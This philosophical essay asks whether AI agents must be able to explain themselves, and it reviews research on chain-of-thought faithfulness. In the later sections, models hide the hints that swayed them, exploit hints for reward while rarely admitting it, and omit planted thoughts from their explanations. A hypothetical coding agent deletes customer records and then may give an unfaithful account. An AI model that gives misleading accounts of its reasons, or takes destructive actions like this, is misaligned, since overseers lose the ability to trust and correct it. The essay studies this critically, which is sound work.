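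It is less clear whether the planned rhyme is an intention in Bratman's sense. Friedman and Duede discuss an analysis by Williams, who argues that such representations meet several of the conditions. They help bring about what they represent, they can concern words at least ten tokens ahead, and they can be fairly abstract. But a rhyme that the model doesn't choose can still influence the line, whereas someone who has formed an intention is supposed to have settled the matter. Friedman and Duede reply that people also let a Plan B affect what they do. Someone driving to the airport might choose the road that passes the railway station so that they can take a train if the traffic gets worse.

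The influence of "habit" doesn't rule out a commitment to "rabbit", but it isn't evidence for one either. For that, we would want to see the model resist reconsidering its choice or reject options that conflict with it, and a line of verse gives it little opportunity to do either. The coding agent's plans have to last for hours, and some of them are in its notes. The rhyme experiment shows that the same kind of network can plan within a single reply, but not that a plan in the notes guides the agent's edits.

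### Why probes still need behaviour

Friedman and Duede doubt these methods partly because a well-known probe for truth failed on test sentences containing negations, so it wasn't detecting truth in general. A probe that handles negations correctly may still be detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely believed by experts.

They also ask how a probe could distinguish believing something from accepting it for practical purposes. If the coding agent treats the existing tests as correct, it might believe they are correct, or it might assume so because it has to start somewhere. Either state could be present in the activations and guide its edits, so the difference would show only if someone changed the circumstances. An agent that merely accepts that the tests are correct should check them when a mistake would have serious consequences, whereas a belief should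 change mainly with the evidence.

Inspection is still useful because behaviour has the opposite weakness. When the agent leaves a test alone, we can't tell from its behaviour whether it considered the test and approved it or never considered it. A probe could help us tell, especially if an intervention confirmed the result. The best evidence that the agent is pursuing correct invoices would combine inspection with behavioural testing. Researchers would find a representation of whether the totals are right, alter it, and correctly predict how the agent's edits would change across several different tasks.

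### When the weights are closed

Goldstein and Levinstein say that we have perfect access to what happens inside language models. Someone who has the weights can indeed record every number and repeat every calculation, but can interpret only some of the numbers. The features that Anthropic studied come from a simplified copy of the model, which may leave out part of what the original does. We also learn little about the rest of the model's computation from finding a plan in one couplet.

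Most of the strongest models are closed, so people outside the company can't alter their activations or train probes on them. They have to rely on the company's own research, as with the rhyme experiment, or study an open model such as GPT-OSS-20B and hope that the closed one works similarly. Some companies let users see the probabilities of the model's output tokens, but these are a poor substitute for activations. Arghal and colleagues found that once their model had reasoned, it gave its chosen move a probability close to 1, even on grids where it would make different moves on different attempts, so they had to estimate its uncertainty by running it repeatedly.

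The engineer who uses a coding agent built on a closed model can still change whatever the scaffold stores outside the model. If the memory file says "Plan: change the invoice function and leave the discount table alone", the engineer can restore the agent to the same point several times and, in half of the runs, swap the function and the table in the note. If the agent edits the discount table in those runs, the note was guiding its behaviour. If it still edits the invoice function, its plan was somewhere else or it didn't have one. The engineer can also offer the agent choices like the bets on the server, since this only requires observing its behaviour. That would show how well its choices reflect the chance that a restart will work, but not whether it has a model of the server or something more like Block's table.

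## Deciding whether an agent must be able to explain itself

None of the tests so far requires the coding agent to explain its actions. An engineer could change its surroundings, edit its notes and train probes on its activations, and get the same results from a system that never wrote about itself. Many people would still hesitate to call such a system an agent, and some of the best-known philosophy of action seems to support them, because it connects acting with having an answer to the question "Why did you do that?"

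### Anscombe's "Why?"

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Someone who knocked a cup off a table might say that a face at the window made them jump, but this only gives a cause. Someone who killed a man and says "He killed my father" gives a reason, even though this also mentions an earlier event. Anscombe warns that the definition may be circular, because picking out the right sense of "Why?" requires already knowing what a reason for acting is.

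The question doesn't apply if the honest answer is "I was not aware I was doing that". In Anscombe's most famous example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house to kill the people who live there. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching essay, points out that he can say why he is poisoning them but may not have realized he is also tapping out a rhythm with the pump. His single action is then intentional under the first description but not the second. Similarly, if the coding agent that deleted the customer records represented its command only as "clear the old test table", it might have cleared a table intentionally without intentionally deleting the records.

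Anscombe also holds that people know their own intentional actions without observation. For example, you don't have to look at your hand to say that you are writing a letter. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that the question "Why?" doesn't apply if you know what you are doing only because you noticed it.

Anscombe illustrates the difference with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists include butter but the man bought margarine instead, the man's mistake is in what he did and the detective's is in what he wrote. The coding agent can write both kinds of text. A note that says "Plan: change the invoice function" is like the shopper's list, because if the agent then edits something else, the mistake is in the edit. When the user asks the next morning why it edited the tax module, the agent may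 just read the log and write a plausible account, which is more like the detective's list. People who ask AI systems for explanations usually want to know what the system intended to do, but they may be getting an account pieced together from a record of what it did.

None of this means that an agent must be able to answer. Anscombe says that "Why?" still applies when the agent replies "For no particular reason" or "I don't know why I did it". She also attributes intentions to animals. We can say that a cat is crouching and creeping along in order to stalk a bird, although the cat can't tell us. She holds that "intentional" relates to a form of description of events, and that setting out the reasoning behind an action describes an order in the action, not a process that went through the agent's mind. *Intention* therefore gives little support to the claim that a system must be able to explain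 itself to count as an agent.

O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, doubts even that "Why?" applies to every intentional action. Suppose someone idly raises a hand and, when a friend asks why, says "No reason". Anscombe compares this to answering "None" when someone asks how much money is in your pocket. O'Brien replies that zero is an amount of money but "no reason" is not a reason, and that the answer "No reason" corrects a mistake in the question, as "I didn't steal the tarts!" does when someone asks why you stole them.

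O'Brien thinks we usually expect an answer because adults have complex rational capacities and seldom do anything without seeing some point in it. This would also explain why we ask people for the reasons behind their beliefs and failed attempts, though neither are intentional actions. If O'Brien is right, we can learn from the question what kind of agent we are usually talking to, but not what all action consists of.

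### Grasping reasons as reasons

In a more demanding tradition, agents must be aware of their reasons. *The Activity of Reason* (Korsgaard, 2009) begins by contrasting people with other animals. An animal perceives things as to be eaten, avoided or cared for, and these perceptions cause it to act. A person is also aware that what they perceive inclines them to act, and can therefore ask whether to do so. Korsgaard calls this gap between inclination and action "reflective distance". On this account, a reason is a ground for belief or action that the person has endorsed.

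The philosopher David Velleman reaches a similar position. A child knocks a glass off a table, and your hand catches it before you realize what is happening. The movement has a goal, but Velleman denies that it is a full action. If an older child calls "Catch!" and throws you the glass, you know what you are going to do before you move, and you move partly because you know it. Velleman has also described agents as trying to do what makes sense to them, so that they understand their own conduct as they act.

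Both philosophers are describing agency at its most developed. Velleman says so explicitly, and Korsgaard attributes actions to animals too. Ferrero, in *Action*, notes that philosophers of action are mainly interested in this "full-blooded" agency, which is characteristic of adult humans. So their accounts don't show that only full-blooded agents can act.

Neither account requires speech. Someone who has lost the ability to speak or write after a stroke can still wonder whether to accept an operation and decide against it for a reason. Korsgaard requires this assessment, and a statement of reasons is only one way to express it.

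Requiring people to judge that a reason is good before they act on it could also lead to a regress. If they make that judgement for reasons too, they would need another judgement first, and so on without end. Korsgaard (2008), in *Acting for a Reason*, suggests avoiding the regress by making the awareness part of the motivation itself. Someone who acts for a reason responds to a consideration and, in doing so, is conscious that the response is appropriate. This makes the requirement harder to test. An assessor can look for a separate step in which a system evaluates its plan, but it is unclear what to look for if the evaluation is part of the system's motivation.

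### Responsibility as answerability

The strongest case for requiring explanations comes from theories of responsibility. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson distinguished two attitudes we can take towards someone. We can treat them as a participant in a relationship, whom we may thank, resent or ask for an apology, or objectively, as something to manage or train. Facal reports that Alexis Morin-Martel, a philosopher who works on trust, used this distinction at the symposium on agency and argued that ordinary social life depends on treating other people as answerable, meaning able to explain themselves, apologize and be accountable.

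T. M. Scanlon developed this idea into a theory of responsibility. *Answerability Without Answers* (2014) describes this approach and defines answering for an action as giving reasons that at least purport to justify it, which is different from reporting its causes. Suppose the coding agent could truthfully say that a pattern in its activations had made the delete command more likely. An engineer might find this very useful, but it would not answer a customer who asks what could have justified deleting the records.

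Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that Scanlon's theory treats two kinds of responsibility as one and neglects a third. Roughly, an action is attributable to people when it expresses what they care about, they are answerable for it when we can ask what they thought justified it, and they are accountable for it when it makes sense to hold them to a demand and resent them if they ignore it. An action can be attributable to someone who isn't answerable for it. For example, a mother might go on helping a violent son while believing that nothing counts in favour of it. Her help expresses her devotion to him, but it may be pointless to ask her to justify it. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, defends a single account of responsibility against Shoemaker. On her account, being responsible for something means being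 open in principle to a demand to justify it.

In either case, the theories are about whether it is appropriate to demand an answer, not whether the answer is a good one. A driver who runs a red light and says "I don't know, I just did" has no justification to offer, but the police officer was right to ask, since it would be odd if people stopped being answerable just because they had no answer.

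At the symposium, Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how professionals use AI, applied a similar idea to judgement. On this view, professional judgement is an activity that someone can justify and defend, which takes more than producing the right output. When a reviewer approves the coding agent's change, for example, an auditor can ask why, and the reviewer has to defend the decision or admit that it was wrong. Korosec-Serfaty argued that AI systems may produce outputs that resemble such judgements without meeting the conditions that make human judgement meaningful.

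### Acting without an explanation

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared a spider walking across the ground with one whose legs a boy moves by pulling on strings. The legs may move in the same way, but only the first spider is guiding them. Frankfurt concluded that purposeful movement doesn't depend on any of the abilities that distinguish people from spiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the spider's activity above involuntary behaviour but below intentional action and the autonomous acts of self-conscious people. If every agent must be able to explain itself, the spider is no more an agent when it walks than when the boy moves its legs.

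Infants reach for toys long before they can say why. Chai and Railton likewise don't include self-explanation among their seven capacities, and mention self-reflection only as an additional capacity of more sophisticated agents.

Whether animals act for reasons is more controversial. *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* distinguishes between an agent that intelligently uses information to achieve a purpose and one that is also aware of its reasons as reasons. The first cares only about the outcome, while the second can also care about whether its action is rational. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, thinks an agent of the first kind can act for reasons. An animal may have reasons from its own perspective in some situations, which Hurley calls "islands of practical rationality", even if it has no general concept of a reason and can't apply the same reasoning elsewhere. Hegarty (2025), in *Practically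 Rational Animals*, argues that animals that invent new means to their ends probably are self-conscious, though not in the conceptual way that followers of Kant require. Hurley and Hegarty disagree about how closely rationality and self-consciousness are connected, but neither makes an animal's reasons depend on whether it can state them.

Even adults do many things that they can't fully explain. In *What Skilled Typists Don't Know About the QWERTY Keyboard*, Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2014) found that people who typed about 72 words a minute with 94% accuracy could place only about 15 of the 26 letters correctly on a blank diagram of a keyboard.

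A defender of the requirement can fairly reply, using Anscombe's earlier point about descriptions, that the typist knows why she is writing the letter and that nobody needs a reason for each finger movement. By the same reasoning, if the coding agent can say why it edited the tax module, failing to say why it chose one variable name over another should not count against it.

### How people misreport their reasons

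People can also be wrong about why they made a choice, even when they seem well placed to explain it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position might have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

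This doesn't prove that the shoppers gave false reasons. *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* distinguishes between a reason why someone acts and a reason for which they act. If you miss a lecture because you overslept, oversleeping explains your absence, but it isn't a reason for which you stayed away. The last pair's position may have led a shopper to think it had a finer knit, and she may have chosen it for that reason. Her explanation would then be true but would leave out the main influence on her choice.

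The results in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) are harder to explain away. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs each person saw, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than about a quarter if we include those who later said they had suspected something. Many justified a choice they had not made. One man said that he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

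The researchers compared these explanations with people's explanations of their real choices, and found no differences in how emotional, specific or certain they were. The effect, which they call choice blindness, also occurs with moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly reversed two of the statements that people had rated on a questionnaire. Of the 160 people, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and 53% argued unequivocally at least once for the opposite of their original view.

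The researchers designed these experiments to produce mistakes, so the results don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. If you ask someone why they are carrying an umbrella, you can normally believe the answer. But nobody denies that the man who mentioned the earrings made a choice, or that he was still an agent during the trick. At most, then, an agent must be able to give true explanations in general, though not every time, and it would be unfair to require more of an AI system.

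### Butlin and Dung on acting for reasons

Some artificial systems seem to act for reasons they cannot state. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that reinforcement learners can meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to look ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

Suppose a warehouse robot can take a short corridor or a long one. The short one takes 5 minutes if it is clear and 20 if it is blocked, and the robot has learned that it is blocked 40% of the time. The long one always takes 9. The robot calculates an expected time for the short corridor of

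$$0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 20 = 11 \text{ minutes}$$

so it takes the long one. If the chance of a blockage fell below about 27%, it would switch. The frequent blockages count in favour of the long corridor, given the robot's goal, and the robot takes that corridor because it represents them. This is what Butlin means by acting for a reason. The robot has no language, so it can't tell anyone.

An engineer could add a small program that reads these numbers and prints "I took the long corridor because the short one is often blocked". The statement would be true, but the robot would choose its route exactly as before. If the robot did not act for a reason without this program, it is hard to see how adding the program could make it do so.

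Dung counts representing outcomes and choosing between them only as goal-directed control. When you reach for a cup, your brain calculates the likely results of possible movements, but you can't reflect on or experience these calculations. If goal-directed control were enough for intentional action, such processes might qualify. Dung thinks that a reason must be a reason for the system itself, and that in humans this often involves being able to reflect on it or call it consciously to mind.

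The comparison with the brain is less convincing for the robot. We hesitate to attribute reasons to a person's motor system partly because there is a whole person who has reasons for wanting the cup. The robot's calculation determines where the entire robot goes, so it is not a small part of some larger agent. But Dung is right that the robot cannot consider whether saving time is worth anything, or whether the blockages are a good enough reason to go the long way round. Butlin accepts that many philosophers mean something more demanding by "intentional action", so the disagreement is partly about which ability the term should refer to.

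Dung's own test for acting for reasons, which combines beliefs with reflection on one's reasons, gives a sufficient condition. Dung leaves open whether it is also necessary, because a system may have other ways to make its reasons its own. The test therefore doesn't prove that a system that can't reflect has no reasons. A system that fails the test could still be an agent, since Dung requires only minimal goal-directedness of every agent.

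*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) goes further than Butlin by arguing that even learners without a model of their environment can have intent. One practical motive for this view is that some harms, such as deception, are defined in terms of intent. But the view seems too generous as an account of acting for reasons. The model-free rat described earlier had no record of what the lever produced, so it pressed the lever even though the pellets would make it ill.

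### Where the argument against AI agency fails

The argument that a system is not an agent because it can't explain itself rests on the premises that every agent can explain its decisions and that this system can't explain its decisions. The conclusion follows only if "explain" has the same meaning in both. The table shows whether the argument works under each of the four meanings distinguished at the start, with "agent" used in the minimal sense of something that pursues goals.

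| Meaning of "explain" | Is it true of every minimal agent? | Is it false of a language model? |
|---|---|---|
| A true explanation exists | Plausibly | No, there is some true account of how it produced its output |
| The system can state an explanation | No, the spider can't | No, it does so readily |
| The system's statement is true | No, the spider makes none and people are sometimes wrong | Often uncertain |
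| Other people can reconstruct what happened from records | No, the spider leaves none | It depends on what the operator saved |

The argument works only if some row has a "yes" in both columns, and none does. It can still sound convincing because people switch meanings between the premises. They accept the first because there must be some explanation of what an agent does, and the second because they don't trust what the model says about itself.

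The premise about every agent also fails if "agent" means something that acts for reasons in Butlin's sense, as the robot shows. Korsgaard's kind of agency does require a system to be able to assess its reasons, but not to report the result. An inability to explain its decisions would be evidence that a system couldn't assess its reasons, but only if the system could otherwise express itself.

Answerable agency still requires some ability to explain oneself. It makes little sense to demand a justification from something that can't understand the demand, offer considerations that bear on its conduct, or change course when those considerations turn out to be bad. Keshet's requirement that an agent be able to justify or repudiate its actions fits this kind of agency. A toddler doesn't meet it, so we don't hold the toddler answerable for throwing a cup, but we still say that the toddler threw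 it.

It also matters that the coding agent's justifications are true, though not every one has to be. If they never had anything to do with what produced its edits, the agent would be like a press officer defending someone else's decisions, and arguing with it would not affect its next edit.

Anscombe suggests one way to check whether a stated purpose is real. If someone says they are doing one thing in order to bring about another, they can't accept that it won't have that result and still claim that purpose. Suppose the coding agent says it is editing the invoice function so that discounts apply only once, and the engineer shows it that the program no longer uses this function. If the agent accepts this and carries on with the same edit for the same stated reason, the statement doesn't describe its intention. Passing this check wouldn't make the agent answerable, because it might still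 be unable to question whether the purpose was worth pursuing or to disown what it had done.

### Why fluent explanations prove little

A system that can't explain its decisions may still be an agent. A good explanation doesn't show that a system is an agent either, because developers can train systems to produce explanations. Language models learn from a huge amount of text in which people give reasons, and developers can reward the answers that readers find most convincing. Neither kind of training requires the reasons a system gives to be the ones that produced its decision.

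If a language model were connected to a thermostat and said "I thought you might be getting cold" whenever the heating came on, the switch would still depend only on the temperature. The combined system would explain itself better than any animal can, but the thermostat would have no more agency than before. A single reply from a language model is a less extreme case, because the same network produces both the answer and the explanation, so the two may be connected, though this isn't guaranteed.

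The choice blindness experiments show that fluency is weak evidence even in people, because a listener could not have told from the quality of the explanations which choices were real.

Explanations can also mislead people about what kind of system they are using. Korosec-Serfaty reported research suggesting that explainability, transparency and reliability don't necessarily stop people from treating a system as human, and sometimes strengthen the impression that it reasons or acts. Some explanations help people think critically, but others lead them to rely on the system too much. People tended to be more critical when they were uncertain about the system's recommendation.

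Morin-Martel worries about the opposite mistake. As it becomes harder to tell people from AI systems, we may develop "agentic distrust", a suspicion that whoever we are talking to is not really an agent. We might then ignore or manage a real person who deserved an answer. A company could treat a customer this way if it assumes that a chatbot wrote their polite, well-organized complaint about the deleted records.

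An explanation can still be useful evidence alongside other tests. Dung suggests looking for reflection by checking how flexible a system's decisions are and testing whether it can monitor its own thinking, and adds that verbal reasoning and methods for tracking internal representations can help with AI. If the coding agent says it left the discount table alone because other modules use it, then edits the table after learning that they no longer do, its explanation could have helped us predict the edit. The thermostat's narrator could make equally sensible remarks, but they wouldn't help us predict when the heating will come on.

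### Who has to explain

Whether a system is an agent is also separate from whether someone owes an explanation of what it did. If a bridge collapses, its engineers may have to explain why, although nobody thinks the bridge is an agent. A bank may owe a customer an explanation of a credit score even if a simple formula produced it. Conversely, jurors in an English criminal trial are agents making a serious decision, but they give no reasons for their verdict.

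For AI systems, the duty to explain can fall on the developer, the company that uses the system, or the person who approved its work. What the law requires of them depends on the rules that apply to the decision. A company's duty does not depend on whether the system is an agent. If it did, the company could say that a system that explains itself should answer for its own mistakes, or that a system that can't is only a tool and nobody could have known what it would do. Neither excuse would satisfy the customers whose records disappeared. They can reasonably ask why the company gave the coding agent permission to delete the table and why there was no backup. The agent may be able to say something about its command, but only the people who made those two decisions can justify them.

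## Checking whether a model's account of its decision is true

Suppose the engineer asks the coding agent why it deleted the customer records, and it replies that the table looked like leftover test data. If this is true, clearer names for the live tables might prevent another deletion. But if the agent ran the command because it was following an old note in its memory file, new names won't help and the engineer should correct the note. Both explanations sound plausible, so the engineer has to find out whether the agent's is faithful, meaning that it gives the actual cause of the decision.

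A faithful explanation can contain a false belief, since the agent may really have acted on the mistaken belief that the table held test data. An explanation can also be unfaithful even if its facts are correct. The agent might correctly point out that the table had no documentation when this had nothing to do with why it ran the command.

### Changing a factor and reading the explanation

The usual test is to change something that might influence the decision, see whether the decision changes, and check whether the explanation mentions what was changed. The single prompt about invoices can serve as an example, though the numbers here are invented. The function applies the discount twice, but it also contains a slightly odd line about tax. The engineer sends the prompt 200 times unchanged, and 200 times with a code comment saying that a colleague, Priya, suspects the tax line.

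| | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that blame the discount line | 170 | 90 |
| Replies that blame the tax line | 30 | 110 |
| Of these, replies that mention Priya's comment | – | 44 |

The effect of the comment on the diagnosis is

$$P(\text{tax} \mid \text{comment}) - P(\text{tax} \mid \text{no comment}) = \frac{110}{200} - \frac{30}{200} = 0.40$$

so it clearly matters. The obvious score for faithfulness is 44 out of 110, or 40%. But about 30 of those 110 replies would probably have blamed the tax line anyway, so they had no influence to report. That leaves about 80 replies that the comment changed. If all 30 of the others happened to mention Priya, only 14 of the 80 did (17.5%). If none of the others did, 44 of the 80 did (55%). Researchers usually narrow this range by first getting the model's answer to each question without the hint, and then counting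 only the questions where the hint changed it.

As in the earlier tests, the engineer should also try an irrelevant change, such as a comment that has no bearing on the bug.

This test catches explanations that leave out something important, but an explanation can also include something that made no difference. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test for this, in which researchers alter the factors in the prompt that the model's reasoning presented as decisive and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. If the model marks the tax line as wrong and gives early rounding as the reason, the engineer can correct the rounding and ask again. If the model still marks the line as wrong, it was probably relying on something else.

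### Reasoning before the answer and explanation after it

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can help to produce the answer because each new token depends on the text so far, whereas an explanation requested afterwards can't have influenced the decision it describes. Researchers can therefore run an additional test on a chain of thought, which is to alter it and see whether the answer changes.

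Reasoning written before an answer doesn't necessarily affect it. Someone showing their working for 2 + 3 will write 5 even if the working contains a mistake, but a mistake in a long multiplication usually carries through to the result. Language models seem to behave similarly. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning to see whether they affect what follows, and finds that the role of the reasoning depends on the task's difficulty. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites a finding by Boppana and colleagues that reasoning can be "performative", with the model continuing to write long after it has settled on an answer.

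A reviewer might therefore learn a lot from the coding agent's reasoning about a bug that took it three hours, but much less from its reasoning about a spelling mistake.

### Hints that models use and don't mention

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) is the classic demonstration that a chain of thought can omit an important influence. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues added features to the prompt that pointed towards a particular answer, such as a pattern in the position of the correct options or a suggestion from someone with authority. The models' answers moved towards the suggested ones, but their reasoning gave other grounds without mentioning these features.

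Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on two models that had. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it just to be brief. When further training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

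Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these runs for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest share, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The share depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The reasoning least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%), followed by those that appealed to a professor's opinion (53.9%).

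Deciding whether a piece of reasoning has acknowledged a hint is hard. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall acknowledgment rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and some of them agreed about the professor hints hardly more often than chance. In another comparison, the choice of method changed the rate by as much as 30 points. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but a gap of 50 points is probably real.

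In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the model's reasoning with the answer a user would see. Young took 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer the hint pointed to, and searched both texts for words connected with the hint.

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
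| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme example. Its reasoning contained such words in 93% of 819 cases, but its answers never did. A user who reads only the answer would usually not know that the hint had influenced it.

These figures are rough. A model that gets a four-option question wrong will pick the hinted answer a third of the time by luck, so some of the 10,506 cases are mistakes that the hint didn't cause. A keyword is also weak evidence that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. For the professor hints, a word such as "professor" or "expert" appeared in 97.6% of cases, but a language model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the professor's influence in only 53.9%. Reasoning can mention that a professor favours B, go through the chemistry, and conclude that B is right without acknowledging that the professor's view decided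 the answer.

Young suggests that the difference between reasoning and answer is a side effect of training that rewards only the final answer. If so, the information was available to the system, which learned in training to leave it out of the answer. The answer would then be a poor account of the decision, but the system might have been able to give a better one.

None of this shows that the models had no goal. A professor's opinion is decent evidence about chemistry, so a system trying to answer correctly might well follow it. A system that exploits a leaked answer key is, if anything, acting as though a high score were its goal. The shoppers who chose stockings by position were also trying to pick the best pair, and they didn't mention position either. The hint experiments are evidence that a system lacks self-knowledge or doesn't express it. Whether it has goals is a separate question,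 which the tests described earlier address.

### Whether an omission makes an explanation unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A language model performs so many calculations at once that any description a few sentences long has to leave most of them out. So reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may still be accurate about what it includes.

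They began by repeating the test on three fairly small models, and found that at least 80% of the relevant explanations failed it. They then sampled 128 explanations for each question, kept those that followed the hint, and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ explanations would mention it. If $c$ out of $n$ explanations mention the hint, this chance is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

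When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 with 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, extra attempts made little difference for any model. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness with the professor hint is incompleteness.

A score of 0.9 for 16 attempts can mean that only one in eight explanations mentions the hint, since the formula gives 0.90 when 16 of 128 do. A customer who asks the coding agent why it deleted their records will get only one explanation. The result still matters for self-knowledge, because a model that sometimes mentions the professor can evidently put that influence into words. There is little sign that these models could do the same for the black squares.

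Zaman and Srivastava also applied other tests to the explanations that had failed. In one test, the reasoning is replaced with three dots and counts as faithful if the answer then changes. In many settings, over 20% of these explanations passed, and in one setting 60% did. Another test makes the model unlearn individual steps of its reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the explanations that could be tested this way passed.

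But these tests show only whether the reasoning, or the knowledge behind it, contributed to the answer, not whether the reasoning named everything important. Suppose that Priya's comment leads the model to write a careful but one-sided case against the tax line, and that the model then blames the line because of that case. Replacing the case with dots might change the diagnosis, so the reasoning would count as faithful even though it left out why the case was one-sided. Zaman and Srivastava found that reasoning can carry part of a hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint. They see this as evidence that the reasoning isn't mere rationalization after the event, and they are right that it affects the answer. But the same would be true of a person who is swayed by flattery and then finds respectable arguments.

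Whether the omission matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer doesn't need a list of every calculation behind the coding agent's edit, but does need to know that the agent deleted a table because of an old note. An explanation should at least include any factor that changed the decision and that the listener could do something about.

Developers also can't assume that fixing one kind of unfaithfulness fixes the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes training models to do better on tests that alter either the reasoning text or what the model has learned. It finds that the two kinds of faithfulness are related but asymmetric, so a model's score on one doesn't reliably predict its score on the other.

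### When the explanation describes a different method

An explanation that describes a process that didn't happen is worse than an incomplete one. Lindsey and colleagues, who found the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also traced how that model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the sum is around 92. Another determines that the sum must end in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together, these give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

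The model's training data presumably contained many descriptions of the school method but none of the method the model used. A person guessing how it added the numbers would probably have given the same wrong explanation. This is good evidence that the model's explanation came from general knowledge about arithmetic and not from access to the calculation.

The model's inaccurate explanation of how it adds isn't evidence that it can't add, or that it doesn't have the correct sum as a goal, supposing it has goals at all. The typists who misplaced letters on the keyboard diagram could still type. The explanation would matter more if someone relied on it. A programmer who believed it might expect the model to make mistakes like a schoolchild who forgets to carry, when its real mistakes are likely to be different.

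*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests after-the-fact explanations more systematically. The researchers inserted a thought into a model's private reasoning, such as that it should avoid naming Lincoln or, in one case, that it should leave out Einstein for a bad reason. The models gave the expected answer over 99% of the time without the insertion and far less often with it. When asked to account for their answers, they seldom mentioned the inserted thought, and they almost never mentioned the most objectionable ones. Even Qwen3-235B, which was more open about plausible thoughts, disclosed the extreme ones only 17.9% of the time.

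Here we know what influenced the answer, because the researchers put it there. The model's explanation should include that thought even though somebody planted it, because it helped produce the answer and omitting it would mislead anyone trying to correct the problem. The coding agent's reasoning at the time of the deletion is therefore probably better evidence than its account the next morning, though the hint experiments show that neither is complete.

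### Telling self-knowledge from a good guess

A system's explanation of its decision can be true even if the system has no special knowledge of itself. If you see someone carrying an umbrella on a wet day, you can usually guess why. Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds if they can know things about them in a way that others can't. To find out whether a language model has anything similar, researchers have to compare what it says about itself with what an outsider could work out.

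Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 shoppers with names like Macbeth, each choosing between two items of one kind that differed in five respects. For every shopper they drew five weights at random between −100 and +100. The shopper then chose whichever option had the higher total

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i o_i$$

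where $\omega_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is how much of it the option has. To see how this works, suppose Macbeth cares only about high ceilings (+80) and dislikes large flats (−40). A flat that scores 0.9 for ceilings and 0.5 for size gets 72 − 20 = 52, and beats one that scores 0.4 and 0.1, which gets 32 − 4 = 28.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each shopper, without showing them the shoppers' weights. They worked out which weights the trained models were using from 50 more choices that the models made per shopper. Then, in separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. A correlation of 1 would mean the reported weights matched the ones the models used perfectly, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

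| Correlation of reported weights with those in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports by the trained model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the model already had, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

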